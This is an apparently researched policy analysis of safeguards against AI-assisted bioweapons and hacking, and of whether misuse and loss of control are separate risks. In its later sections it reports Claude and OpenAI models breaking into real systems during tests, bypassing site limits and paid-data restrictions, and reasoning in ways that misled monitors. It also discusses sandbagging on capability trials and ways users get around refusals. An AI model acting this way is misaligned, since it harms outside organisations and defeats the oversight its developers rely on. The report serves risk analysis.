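Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious, telling Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so scientists have good reason to study them, and the US military also funds research on infections that threaten its troops. Bypassing Anthropic's controls might indicate secrecy, or only that the scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert also thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around a ban on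 their country.

Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. To judge whether a project belongs to a weapons programme, he would want to examine the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic reasonably withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, because identifying scientists who may be innocent could endanger them. Without those names, outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, but governments with whom Anthropic shared its findings may be able to.

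Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how people received its report. According to WDBO, it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and a reputation for vigilance might attract investors. Evidence of foreign misuse also supports the restrictions that the company favours. But it disclosed embarrassing details, such as the quick return of banned users, so it is less likely to have written the report only to look good.

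*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Of these, 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main danger was easier access for less skilled groups and states. Anthropic's five cases provide no direct evidence for that concern, because everyone involved was already a working scientist.

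Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with finding and publishing the cases but was troubled that its efforts were voluntary. Gounder notes that no US law required the company to build the filter that caught the chikungunya request, or to tell anyone about it.

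## Restrictions on access and whom they can stop

Most restrictions on misuse began as company decisions. Anthropic added filters for weapons questions to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and in April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. OpenAI held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release in the summer of 2026. Governments moved more slowly. The United States issued new rules on synthetic DNA in November 2026, and by 4 December three bills were pending in Congress that would let the government block a dangerous model.

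### Refusals, classifiers and monitoring

Developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, so refusal doesn't require an outside check. But the model has little information about the user beyond the conversation, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question.

A classifier is a separate program that reads an exchange and stops it if it looks dangerous. The developer can update the classifier without retraining the model. But it covers only the dangers its designers had in mind, which is why Anthropic's classifiers let through most of the venom and toxin research.

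Account monitoring is slower, but it can find patterns that appear only across many conversations. Investigators can then ban the account and warn the authorities. By that time the model may already have given useful help, as happened with the missile programme in Yemen. OpenAI also uses monitoring to adjust the other safeguards, so Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk.

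OpenAI tested Astra's refusals on hacking requests designed to get past them. Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share it did not refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is still about one request in twelve, which is a lot for a model with Astra's abilities. A second safeguard could reduce it further. If a classifier stopped 90% of the requests that the model failed to refuse (an invented figure), the share getting through both would be:

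8.5% × 10% = 0.85%

This calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. But a request that looks harmless to the model may also look harmless to the classifier, so the second safeguard would probably add less protection than calculated.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models in the period its September report covers, and it says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking. This finding is encouraging but weak evidence, because the models were new, only selected organisations could use some of them, and the company can count only the misuse it detects.

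### Vetted users and delayed releases

Under vetted access, a developer gives some abilities only to customers it has checked. When OpenAI released Astra, it reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Organisations must also apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Vetting means the developer doesn't have to guess from a few messages whether a user has a good reason for asking.

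Vetting is better at establishing who people are than what they intend. For example, investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government scientist, who would have had excellent credentials.

A developer can also delay a release or withhold the model. This stops outsiders from using the model unless they steal it, and gives defenders time to repair their systems. The protection lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model. The developer can still use the model internally, where outside researchers have less opportunity to study it.

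### What legitimate users lose

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Biologists have had similar trouble, both in LatchBio's tests of routine research tasks and in Turner's attempt to check a review.

Even an accurate classifier will mostly stop innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 10 million exchanges are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 malicious exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones.

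malicious exchanges flagged: 100 × 99% = 99

harmless exchanges flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 10,000

Only about 1% of the flagged exchanges would be malicious. A less sensitive classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attackers. With vetted access, a developer can avoid this trade-off by relaxing the filters for known scientists and keeping them strict for everyone else.

Anthropic has taken this approach with advanced biology. In August 2026 it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company also said it had not made protein design and other research-biology abilities generally available in its most capable model. Anthropic expected such abilities to speed up the development of treatments, but warned that without robust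 safety measures they could help people develop biological weapons. In effect, it treats advanced biology help as safe only for trusted users. The burden probably falls most heavily on small laboratories and independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove their credentials than a large university.

Some experts want to restrict biological data as well. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Owens that she was most concerned about open-source tools and data, including those from universities, because companies already keep much of theirs private. She proposes letting only legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. Owens points out that restricting public data could slow scientific progress. The proposal would slow it least if the dangerous datasets were few and easy to identify.

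### Screening orders for DNA

An operator who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA as well as advice. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from specialist companies or make it on a benchtop machine. Under a screening system, the supplier checks the customer's identity and compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Screening can work no matter which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all.

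The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An executive order in 2023 made screening a condition of federal funding, and a White House framework set out the details in April 2024. A new executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from ASPR, the US health department's office for emergency preparedness. In June 2026, when the replacement was overdue, scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed a letter calling for mandatory screening, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

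The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years.
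- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its main change is that NIST will test both the suppliers and their software, whereas the 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Drew Endy of Stanford University told the journal *Science* that this move towards verification was real progress. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting, presents the policy as turning a voluntary practice into a requirement, but the 2024 framework had already set requirements for federally funded scientists.

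The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both covered and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules also do not apply to the many benchtop machines already in use. NIST has to do much of the work quickly, and its funding is uncertain. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomed the policy, expects it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

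Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap for private buyers. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is. Major US suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market because companies that screen orders now compete with others that save money by not screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that a US law may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

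Screening could burden scientists less than restrictions on AI models, because most researchers order harmless sequences and a supplier needs to verify a customer only occasionally. One of the four goals for 2030 that Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* is low cost and little delay for legitimate customers. They also want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Even if suppliers met both targets, a few would still fill a dangerous order.

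### Blocking individuals and deterring states

The RAND report that Guerra led concerns attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the report sorts possible attackers into six profiles, from poorly resourced individuals to states whose AI and biology capabilities nearly match those of the United States. Governments and companies may be able to block a lone attacker with little training by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly cannot block a state and have to deter it instead. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

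The table applies this reasoning to three kinds of operator. The ratings are rough judgements. They hold only when the developer runs the model on its own computers, so they do not apply to open-weight models.

| Measure | Novice | Trained small group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Classifiers | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Account monitoring | Moderate | Moderate | Weak, but gives warning |
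| Vetted access | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Withheld release | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| DNA-order screening | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Deterrence | Weak | Depends on motive | Strong |

Novices need the most explanation, so they depend heavily on the help that safeguards withhold. Refusals stop many of them but are not reliable enough alone. Classifiers for known weapons are designed for this group. Monitoring may not catch novices before they get some useful answers, but a project that takes months gives investigators time to notice it. Novices also lack the credentials for vetted access, cannot build a substitute for a withheld model, and would struggle to justify an order for dangerous DNA. Deterrence is weak because a person who is ready to commit mass murder may not fear punishment.

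A trained group already knows some of what a model would refuse to explain, so refusals hinder it less. Classifiers still slow it down, and several people working for months leave more traces for investigators than one person asking a few questions. Vetting and DNA screening are only moderately effective because some members may have real credentials and a plausible scientific purpose. Withholding a model works well because a small group cannot train a comparable one. Deterrence might work on a criminal gang that wants to spend its money, but probably not on a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted a catastrophe.

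A state can employ specialists, run its own models and make its own DNA. Refusals, classifiers and screening therefore slow it down at most, and its scientists may pass vetting with genuine qualifications. Monitoring will not stop a state programme either, but it can alert other governments, as Anthropic's reports have done. Withholding a model delays the state until it can train or steal an equivalent. Deterrence is more promising because a government has territory, trade and power to lose, but it requires a good chance that other countries will find out who was responsible.

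RAND also counts preparation for epidemics as a form of deterrence, according to Owens. A country that can detect an outbreak early and produce vaccines quickly is a less attractive target. Unlike a threat of retaliation, these preparations would save lives if deterrence failed or the outbreak were natural.

Another proposal, which ScholarPeer attributes to RAND, is for AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool warning signs. An AI company may notice odd questions and a DNA supplier may notice an odd order, but neither may mean much alone. Pooling them could make several moderate safeguards much more effective against a small group, though companies would have to share information about customers who are mostly innocent. The most difficult of RAND's nine proposals would take more than four years to build, and several would work less well if the United States acted alone.

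Hacking has no step equivalent to ordering DNA. Once a capable model is freely available, defenders have to rely mainly on securing their own systems and catching intruders.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most of these controls. Users run the model on their own computers, so the developer cannot monitor their conversations or ban them. Users can also modify the model to remove its trained refusals. If the developer later finds that the model is dangerous, it cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

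AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated how long open-weight models take to match the hacking abilities of the best closed ones. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

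The estimate of 4 to 7 months is based on a few models and does not cover biology. AISI considers the result from simulated networks weaker evidence than the results from short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027.

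Open-weight models are also cheap. At advertised prices, a full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress on "The Last Ones" than the other two, but an operator with many poorly defended targets might accept weaker performance for the lower price.

The case for openness is practical as well as scientific. A hospital or government department can run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to another company. It can also adapt the model to its needs and does not have to worry that the supplier will change or discontinue it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires direct access to a model's files.

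Defenders benefit from open-weight models for the same reasons. A security team can use one to search private code for flaws without waiting for approval or having a safeguard stop the task halfway. This matters most to small organisations that vetted-access programmes might overlook. If only closed models were available, a few companies and governments would decide which defenders could use the best tools.

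These benefits are real, but they do not require developers to release every model immediately. The lag gives defenders who have access to closed models a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards. This helps only if the repairs reach the organisations that need them. There is a good argument for stricter tests before an open-weight release than before a hosted one, because a company can correct a mistake with a hosted model. For biology, the spread of open-weight models makes DNA screening more valuable, since screening does not depend on any AI company's control over its users.

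### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate advanced AI that were before the US Congress on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
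|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, even for use inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill centred on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its original aim as replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. By December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer.

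The power to stop a release is the most important provision for weapons misuse. A regulator could use it to block a model that gave novices serious help with biological weapons. With an open-weight model, it would be the government's last chance to act. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. That rule seems better suited to loss of control than to misuse, because a misused model may do exactly what its operator wanted.

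A US licence would not necessarily stop a foreign company from publishing a model's files, and both models in AISI's study came from China. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Even if Congress had passed it on 4 December, those measures would not have begun until June 2028, by which time developers could have released several generations of open-weight models.

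## Is misuse a separate risk from loss of control? The argument from 2019 to 2026

A regulator with the power to block a dangerous model can do so without deciding whether the danger comes from its users or from the model itself, but researchers, companies and governments have to decide when they divide money, staff and rules between the two. Since 2019 they have classified the risks in several ways, partly because they had different purposes.

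### Four ways to divide the risks

In 2019, analysts usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Accidents were harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system fails. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes the situations and incentives people face. Their historical example is the railways of Europe before the First World War. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them, but on one prominent view, their interlocking timetables contributed to the war by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies.

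This division is meant to widen the search for remedies. When changing one person's behavior would not remove the danger, governments have to change the incentives through regulation or international agreement.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes four main sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Hendrycks (2024) uses the same four in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. In a race, competition pushes people to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. Organisational risks are human and institutional failings that make catastrophic accidents more likely. Loss of control falls under more than one of these headings, because people in a race might give up control voluntarily, without any AI going rogue.

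*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), groups risks that similar methods could address. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) The four groups are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment means that the AI knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. If the AI does not know that its actions will cause such harm, the paper classes the case as a mistake. Shah, Irpan and colleagues warn that the groups leave some dangers out and also overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of its own files.

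Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm that goes against the developer's intent, so neither definition would cover a developer deliberately using its own model to seize power.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as unemployment. They count loss of control as a malfunction, along with everyday failures such as invented facts and faulty code. Nobody intends these malfunctions, but a chatbot that invents a fact needs a very different remedy from a system that nobody can shut down.

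The table applies the four classifications to the earlier example of two hospital break-ins, one ordered by a gang seeking a ransom and one by an agent seeking computing power.

| Classification | The gang's attack | The agent's unrequested attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident |
| Hendrycks | Malicious use | Rogue AI |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment, or a mistake if the agent did not know it would cause harm |
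| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction |

All four classifications separate the two attacks, but they are not independent, because later writers drew on earlier ones and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both the 2019 article and Google DeepMind's paper.

### The case for treating them separately

The argument for separation has four premises:

1. A model that obeys its operator perfectly will also obey a malicious one, so a complete solution to misalignment could leave misuse untouched.
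2. The remedies differ. A developer can refuse to serve a terrorist, but checking customers does nothing about a model that misbehaves for an honest one.
3. The evidence differs. Researchers study misuse with trials that compare people with and without a model's help, and they study misalignment by testing how the model itself behaves.
4. Blame and deterrence differ. Courts can punish a person who orders an attack, which may discourage others, but nobody knows how to deter a model in this way.

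If all four premises are true, progress against one risk does not guarantee progress against the other, and a company or government needs a plan for each.

### Obedience to whom?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend a strong version of the premise about obedience. They argue that misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, and that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They also think that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it follow a criminal's instructions more reliably.

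Whether alignment increases misuse depends on what the model is aligned with. A model aligned with its user will help a malicious user, but one aligned with its developer's rules may refuse. Developers try to produce the second kind by training models to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that, in principle, alignment need not increase misuse.

However, a model that refuses orders it judges harmful may also reject a legitimate correction, which would make loss of control more likely. Developers try to avoid this by training models to refuse harmful tasks but still accept being stopped. Even if they succeed, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals, and a developer with bad intentions would never add them. The premise is therefore true of a model that obeys whoever is using it, but not of every kind of alignment.

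### Trials with people and tests of models

Companies already keep the evidence for the two risks separate. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) excludes threats in which intentional harm by people plays a central role. Until then, human misuse had been the main reason Anthropic's safety policy came into force.

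One reason Shah and colleagues give for separating the two risks is that researchers can find out whether a model is misaligned in a particular situation by examining the model alone. To judge the risk of misuse, they also have to know who can use the model and what other obstacles those people face.

Evidence about misalignment can be hard to interpret. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. The company first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude regularly described the internet as a simulation.

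Researchers then re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in one of the incidents and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Uplift trials have no equivalent to these re-runs, which supports the premise that the evidence for the two risks differs.

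The two risks are not fully separate, however, because evidence about misuse can depend on alignment. An uplift trial shows how much a model could help a criminal only if the model is trying to help. If it deliberately did badly, its developer would underestimate the risk of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could allow dangerous abilities to go undetected. A developer therefore needs some evidence that a model is not deliberately underperforming before it can trust a trial that finds little risk.

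### Who can be blamed or deterred

According to Shah and colleagues, societies prevent deliberate harm in two ways. Police and other institutions make some attacks impossible, and the threat of punishment deters others. These institutions developed to deal with people. A prison sentence would not deter a model, and it may be unclear what would count as a penalty for one.

But people can still be to blame for harm they didn't intend, as when they knowingly accept a danger under commercial pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a pedestrian killed by one of Uber's self-driving cars in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors.

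Negligence of this kind lies between misuse and a pure accident. The law can deter it by making the developer pay, as the SAFE AI Act would for unintended actions. Deterrence therefore applies to both risks, but it is aimed mainly at the operator in a case of misuse and at the developer in a case of misalignment. Some incidents could involve both misuse and negligence, for example if a criminal used a model whose developer had carelessly left off its safeguards.

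### Agents and the first instruction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed abandoning the distinction between misuse and loss of control. He called the talk a provocation. When people use AI as a tool, they direct each step, but as AI systems become agents, a person can misuse one by telling it to carry out a task on its own. Ngo argued that what happens next may look much the same as if the AI had decided to do the task itself. The two cases differ only in how they start, which he thought may not be the best basis for dividing the risks.

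He then compared the technical problems on each side:

| Concern about misalignment | Similar concern about misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitoring what the AI does | Monitoring what users ask it to do |
| Detecting a model that seems aligned but may later change its behaviour | Detecting a model that someone has secretly trained to change its behaviour on a signal |
| One AI passing hidden messages that make another misbehave | A person writing a request that gets past a model's safeguards |
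| An AI taking power | A few people using AI to take power |

Ngo thinks that researchers who tried hard to prevent misuse would end up doing much of the work needed to prevent misalignment.

The incidents at Anthropic partly support his view. Anthropic found that the classifiers it had built to stop users of Claude Fable 5 from hacking would have blocked its three main incidents, even though nobody had asked for those attacks. Google DeepMind's plans for the two risks also share several measures, including monitoring and limits on access. Strong security around a model's files can hinder both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere.

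A tool used against both misuse and loss of control can fail differently against each. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A developer who tested a monitor only against malicious users, who have to deceive the model, might not discover that the model's own reasoning can mislead the monitor.

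Some work addresses only one of the two risks, such as checking customers' identities to prevent misuse or examining a model's goals to detect misalignment. Ngo is right that the same infrastructure can serve both purposes, but that does not mean one set of tests is enough.

His claim about the first instruction is weaker for the agents in use today, because people often return to an agent after starting it. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators still decided when to move from studying a target to breaking in. An honest operator who sees an agent going wrong will also usually help defenders by trying to stop it, while a malicious operator will try to keep it running. This difference shrinks as agents work for longer without supervision, and it disappears once the operator can no longer stop the agent.

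### The misaligned coalition

Ngo also argued that sound policy depends more on who is involved than on whether the case counts as misuse or misalignment. People who worry about terrorists using biological weapons, for example, may want to restrict open models. But he thinks military programmes probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it. If states are the main danger, open models might be worth having because they help defenders. He likewise considers a misaligned model on a single server in the Bahamas a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major military.

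Ngo suggested focusing on "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that are trying to gain power illegitimately. A terrorist group or a law-breaking company could be one. The humans or the AIs might be in charge, and it might be unclear which, but in his view the people trying to stop a coalition usually do not need to know. He would instead sort coalitions by size. Someone who fears small groups will worry about AI spreading too widely, while someone who fears governments and large companies will worry about too few people controlling it. He wanted a framework that covered both worries so that people working on AI safety would not split into opposing camps.

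The idea works well for a mixed case, such as a misaligned AI that pays criminals to help it. Investigators could cut off the group's money and computers before they knew who was giving the orders. The idea also covers a developer that seizes power with its own model, a case Google DeepMind's definitions leave out.

It works less well for actors that may not be seeking power, such as a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible or a model that does damage while trying to pass a test, although Ngo does count terrorist groups as coalitions. Who is in charge also matters for any remedy that relies on persuasion. A government can threaten, bargain with or offer immunity to the people in a coalition, but this will achieve little if they no longer control the AI.

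The biological weapons example shows that policies against misuse should distinguish between actors, as RAND's six attacker profiles do. It does not show that misuse and misalignment are the same risk. Policymakers have to deal with both terrorists and states, so their policy on open models has to account for both.

### Two risks under one name

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposes nearly the opposite. He thinks the word "misuse" already combines two different dangers and wants to separate them.

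In one kind of misuse, weak actors gain abilities that greatly increase the harm they can do. This is a serious problem only if AI does not strengthen defenders as much. Shlegeris's standard example is a terrorist group that uses AI to build a biological weapon it could not otherwise have made. Most uplift trials and company thresholds address this danger, which is a version of the one Bostrom described in his vulnerable world hypothesis.

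In the other, people who are already powerful gain far more power over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to stage a coup and then maintain a permanent dictatorship, or the head of an AI company might use its best models to take over a country or the world.

Shlegeris's main point is that the usual safeguards address misuse by terrorists but not by powerful people. Training a model to refuse requests and removing its dangerous knowledge can stop a customer, but a company's leaders may be able to use a version without these safeguards. Better computer security keeps out thieves but does not stop people with full authority to use the model. He proposes protection against insider threats and more transparency, so that a small group could not secretly gain control. He worries that people describe work against terrorists as though it addressed misuse in general, and so neglect misuse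 by the powerful, which concerns him more.

One objection is that refusals can hinder insiders too. If the ordinary model refuses to help with a takeover, a chief executive needs access to an unrestricted version. A company could require several people to approve that access and keep a record of it. The safeguard would then depend partly on the company's rules. A government that took control of the company could change those rules, so the objection is less convincing for states.

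His division also appears in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), which treats catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power among a few people as separate families of scenarios that can overlap. Separating them helps when choosing safeguards, because a measure such as limiting the best models to a few trusted organisations can make terrorism less likely while giving those organisations more power.

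Although their proposals differ, Shlegeris and Ngo both think that the size and position of the actor should strongly influence policy, and that a focus on terrorists hides the danger from governments and companies.

### Four questions about real cases

Real incidents show how well the distinction between misuse and loss of control works in practice. According to OpenAI (2026), its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability.

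In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour by Claude. The model had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on protected or paid data, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal impact.

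The table compares these events with the 2025 espionage campaign. The answers about safeguards are judgements, since nobody can replay the events.

| Question | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face intrusion | Cases reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The operators | OpenAI's testers | People at Anthropic |
| Who chose the means? | Mostly the model, while people approved the main steps | The models | The model |
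| Who wanted the harm? | The operators | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Which safeguard would have stopped it? | Refusals that the operators could not get around by lying, or faster detection | A more secure test environment, or possibly the safeguards that OpenAI had turned off | Limits on web access, or a model that respected restrictions |

The cases differ most clearly in who wanted the harm. The spies intended to steal information, but OpenAI's testers wanted to measure what the models could do, not to attack another company. Police could pursue the spies, while OpenAI had to examine its own testing and training.

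The means differ much less across the three columns. In each, a model chose most of the individual steps, which fits Ngo's prediction. A security team that saw only the activity on its own computers might not have been able to tell whether anyone had ordered it. The distinction between misuse and misalignment may matter little to network defenders until they look for the cause.

People also set the original goal in every case. OpenAI said that all the evidence suggests its models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Its statement does not use the phrase "went rogue", which Fatimah (2026) uses in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* and which might suggest that the models had ambitions of their own. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its three main hacking incidents. The models pursued a goal set by people, using means those people would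 have forbidden, which is misalignment in a narrow sense.

None of these events was a full loss of control, a term Bengio and colleagues reserve for situations with no clear path to regaining control. The models in the Hugging Face case acted against OpenAI's wishes, but OpenAI's security team noticed the activity, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems.

The cases overlap most in their safeguards. OpenAI ran the test without its usual classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Those classifiers might have prevented the intrusion, but they would also have blocked much of the test. Companies therefore need other protection, such as more secure test environments and close monitoring, whenever they measure dangerous abilities.

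Anthropic responded in October by cutting off live web access during internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This removes the opportunity for such behaviour during evaluations but does not make the model more trustworthy. It also cannot prevent similar behaviour in ordinary work, where an agent often needs the web.

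### One capability, two dangers

An AI that can build a weapon for a person could in principle build one for itself, so a test of what a model can do is evidence about both misuse and loss of control. If a model cannot attack a well-defended network at all, no operator can use it to do so, and it cannot do so on its own initiative.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a direct example of a capability test that also revealed what a model would do without permission. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the model's hacking safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

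Tests of ability are useful for both risks, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out some dangerous attack. If it can, suppose there is a 10% chance that an operator successfully uses it for the attack, and a 1% chance that the model carries out the attack unasked and nobody stops it. The overall chances are then 2% and 0.2%, and both fall to zero if testing establishes that the model can't carry out the attack.

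misuse: 20% × 10% = 2%

unrequested attack: 20% × 1% = 0.2%

If better tests showed that the chance of the model having the ability was only 2%, both risks would fall tenfold. Vetting customers might halve the risk of misuse, to 1%, but would leave the risk of an unrequested attack at 0.2%.

Researchers cannot determine the size of either risk from a high score on an ability test alone. To assess loss of control, they also need to know how the model behaves when it has an opportunity to cause harm. That behaviour can change without a loss of ability. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time.

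The argument is strongest for hacking, because a model can do nearly all the work itself. A model can't do laboratory work by itself, so to make a biological weapon it would have to persuade, pay or trick people to do it, or gain control of automated equipment. Trials with novices are still relevant, because those helpers might be novices following the model's instructions. But a helper who didn't know the purpose might ask questions or stop, whereas a willing attacker would continue. The same trial result could therefore imply different levels of danger from misuse and from a misaligned AI.

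### Which risk should come first?

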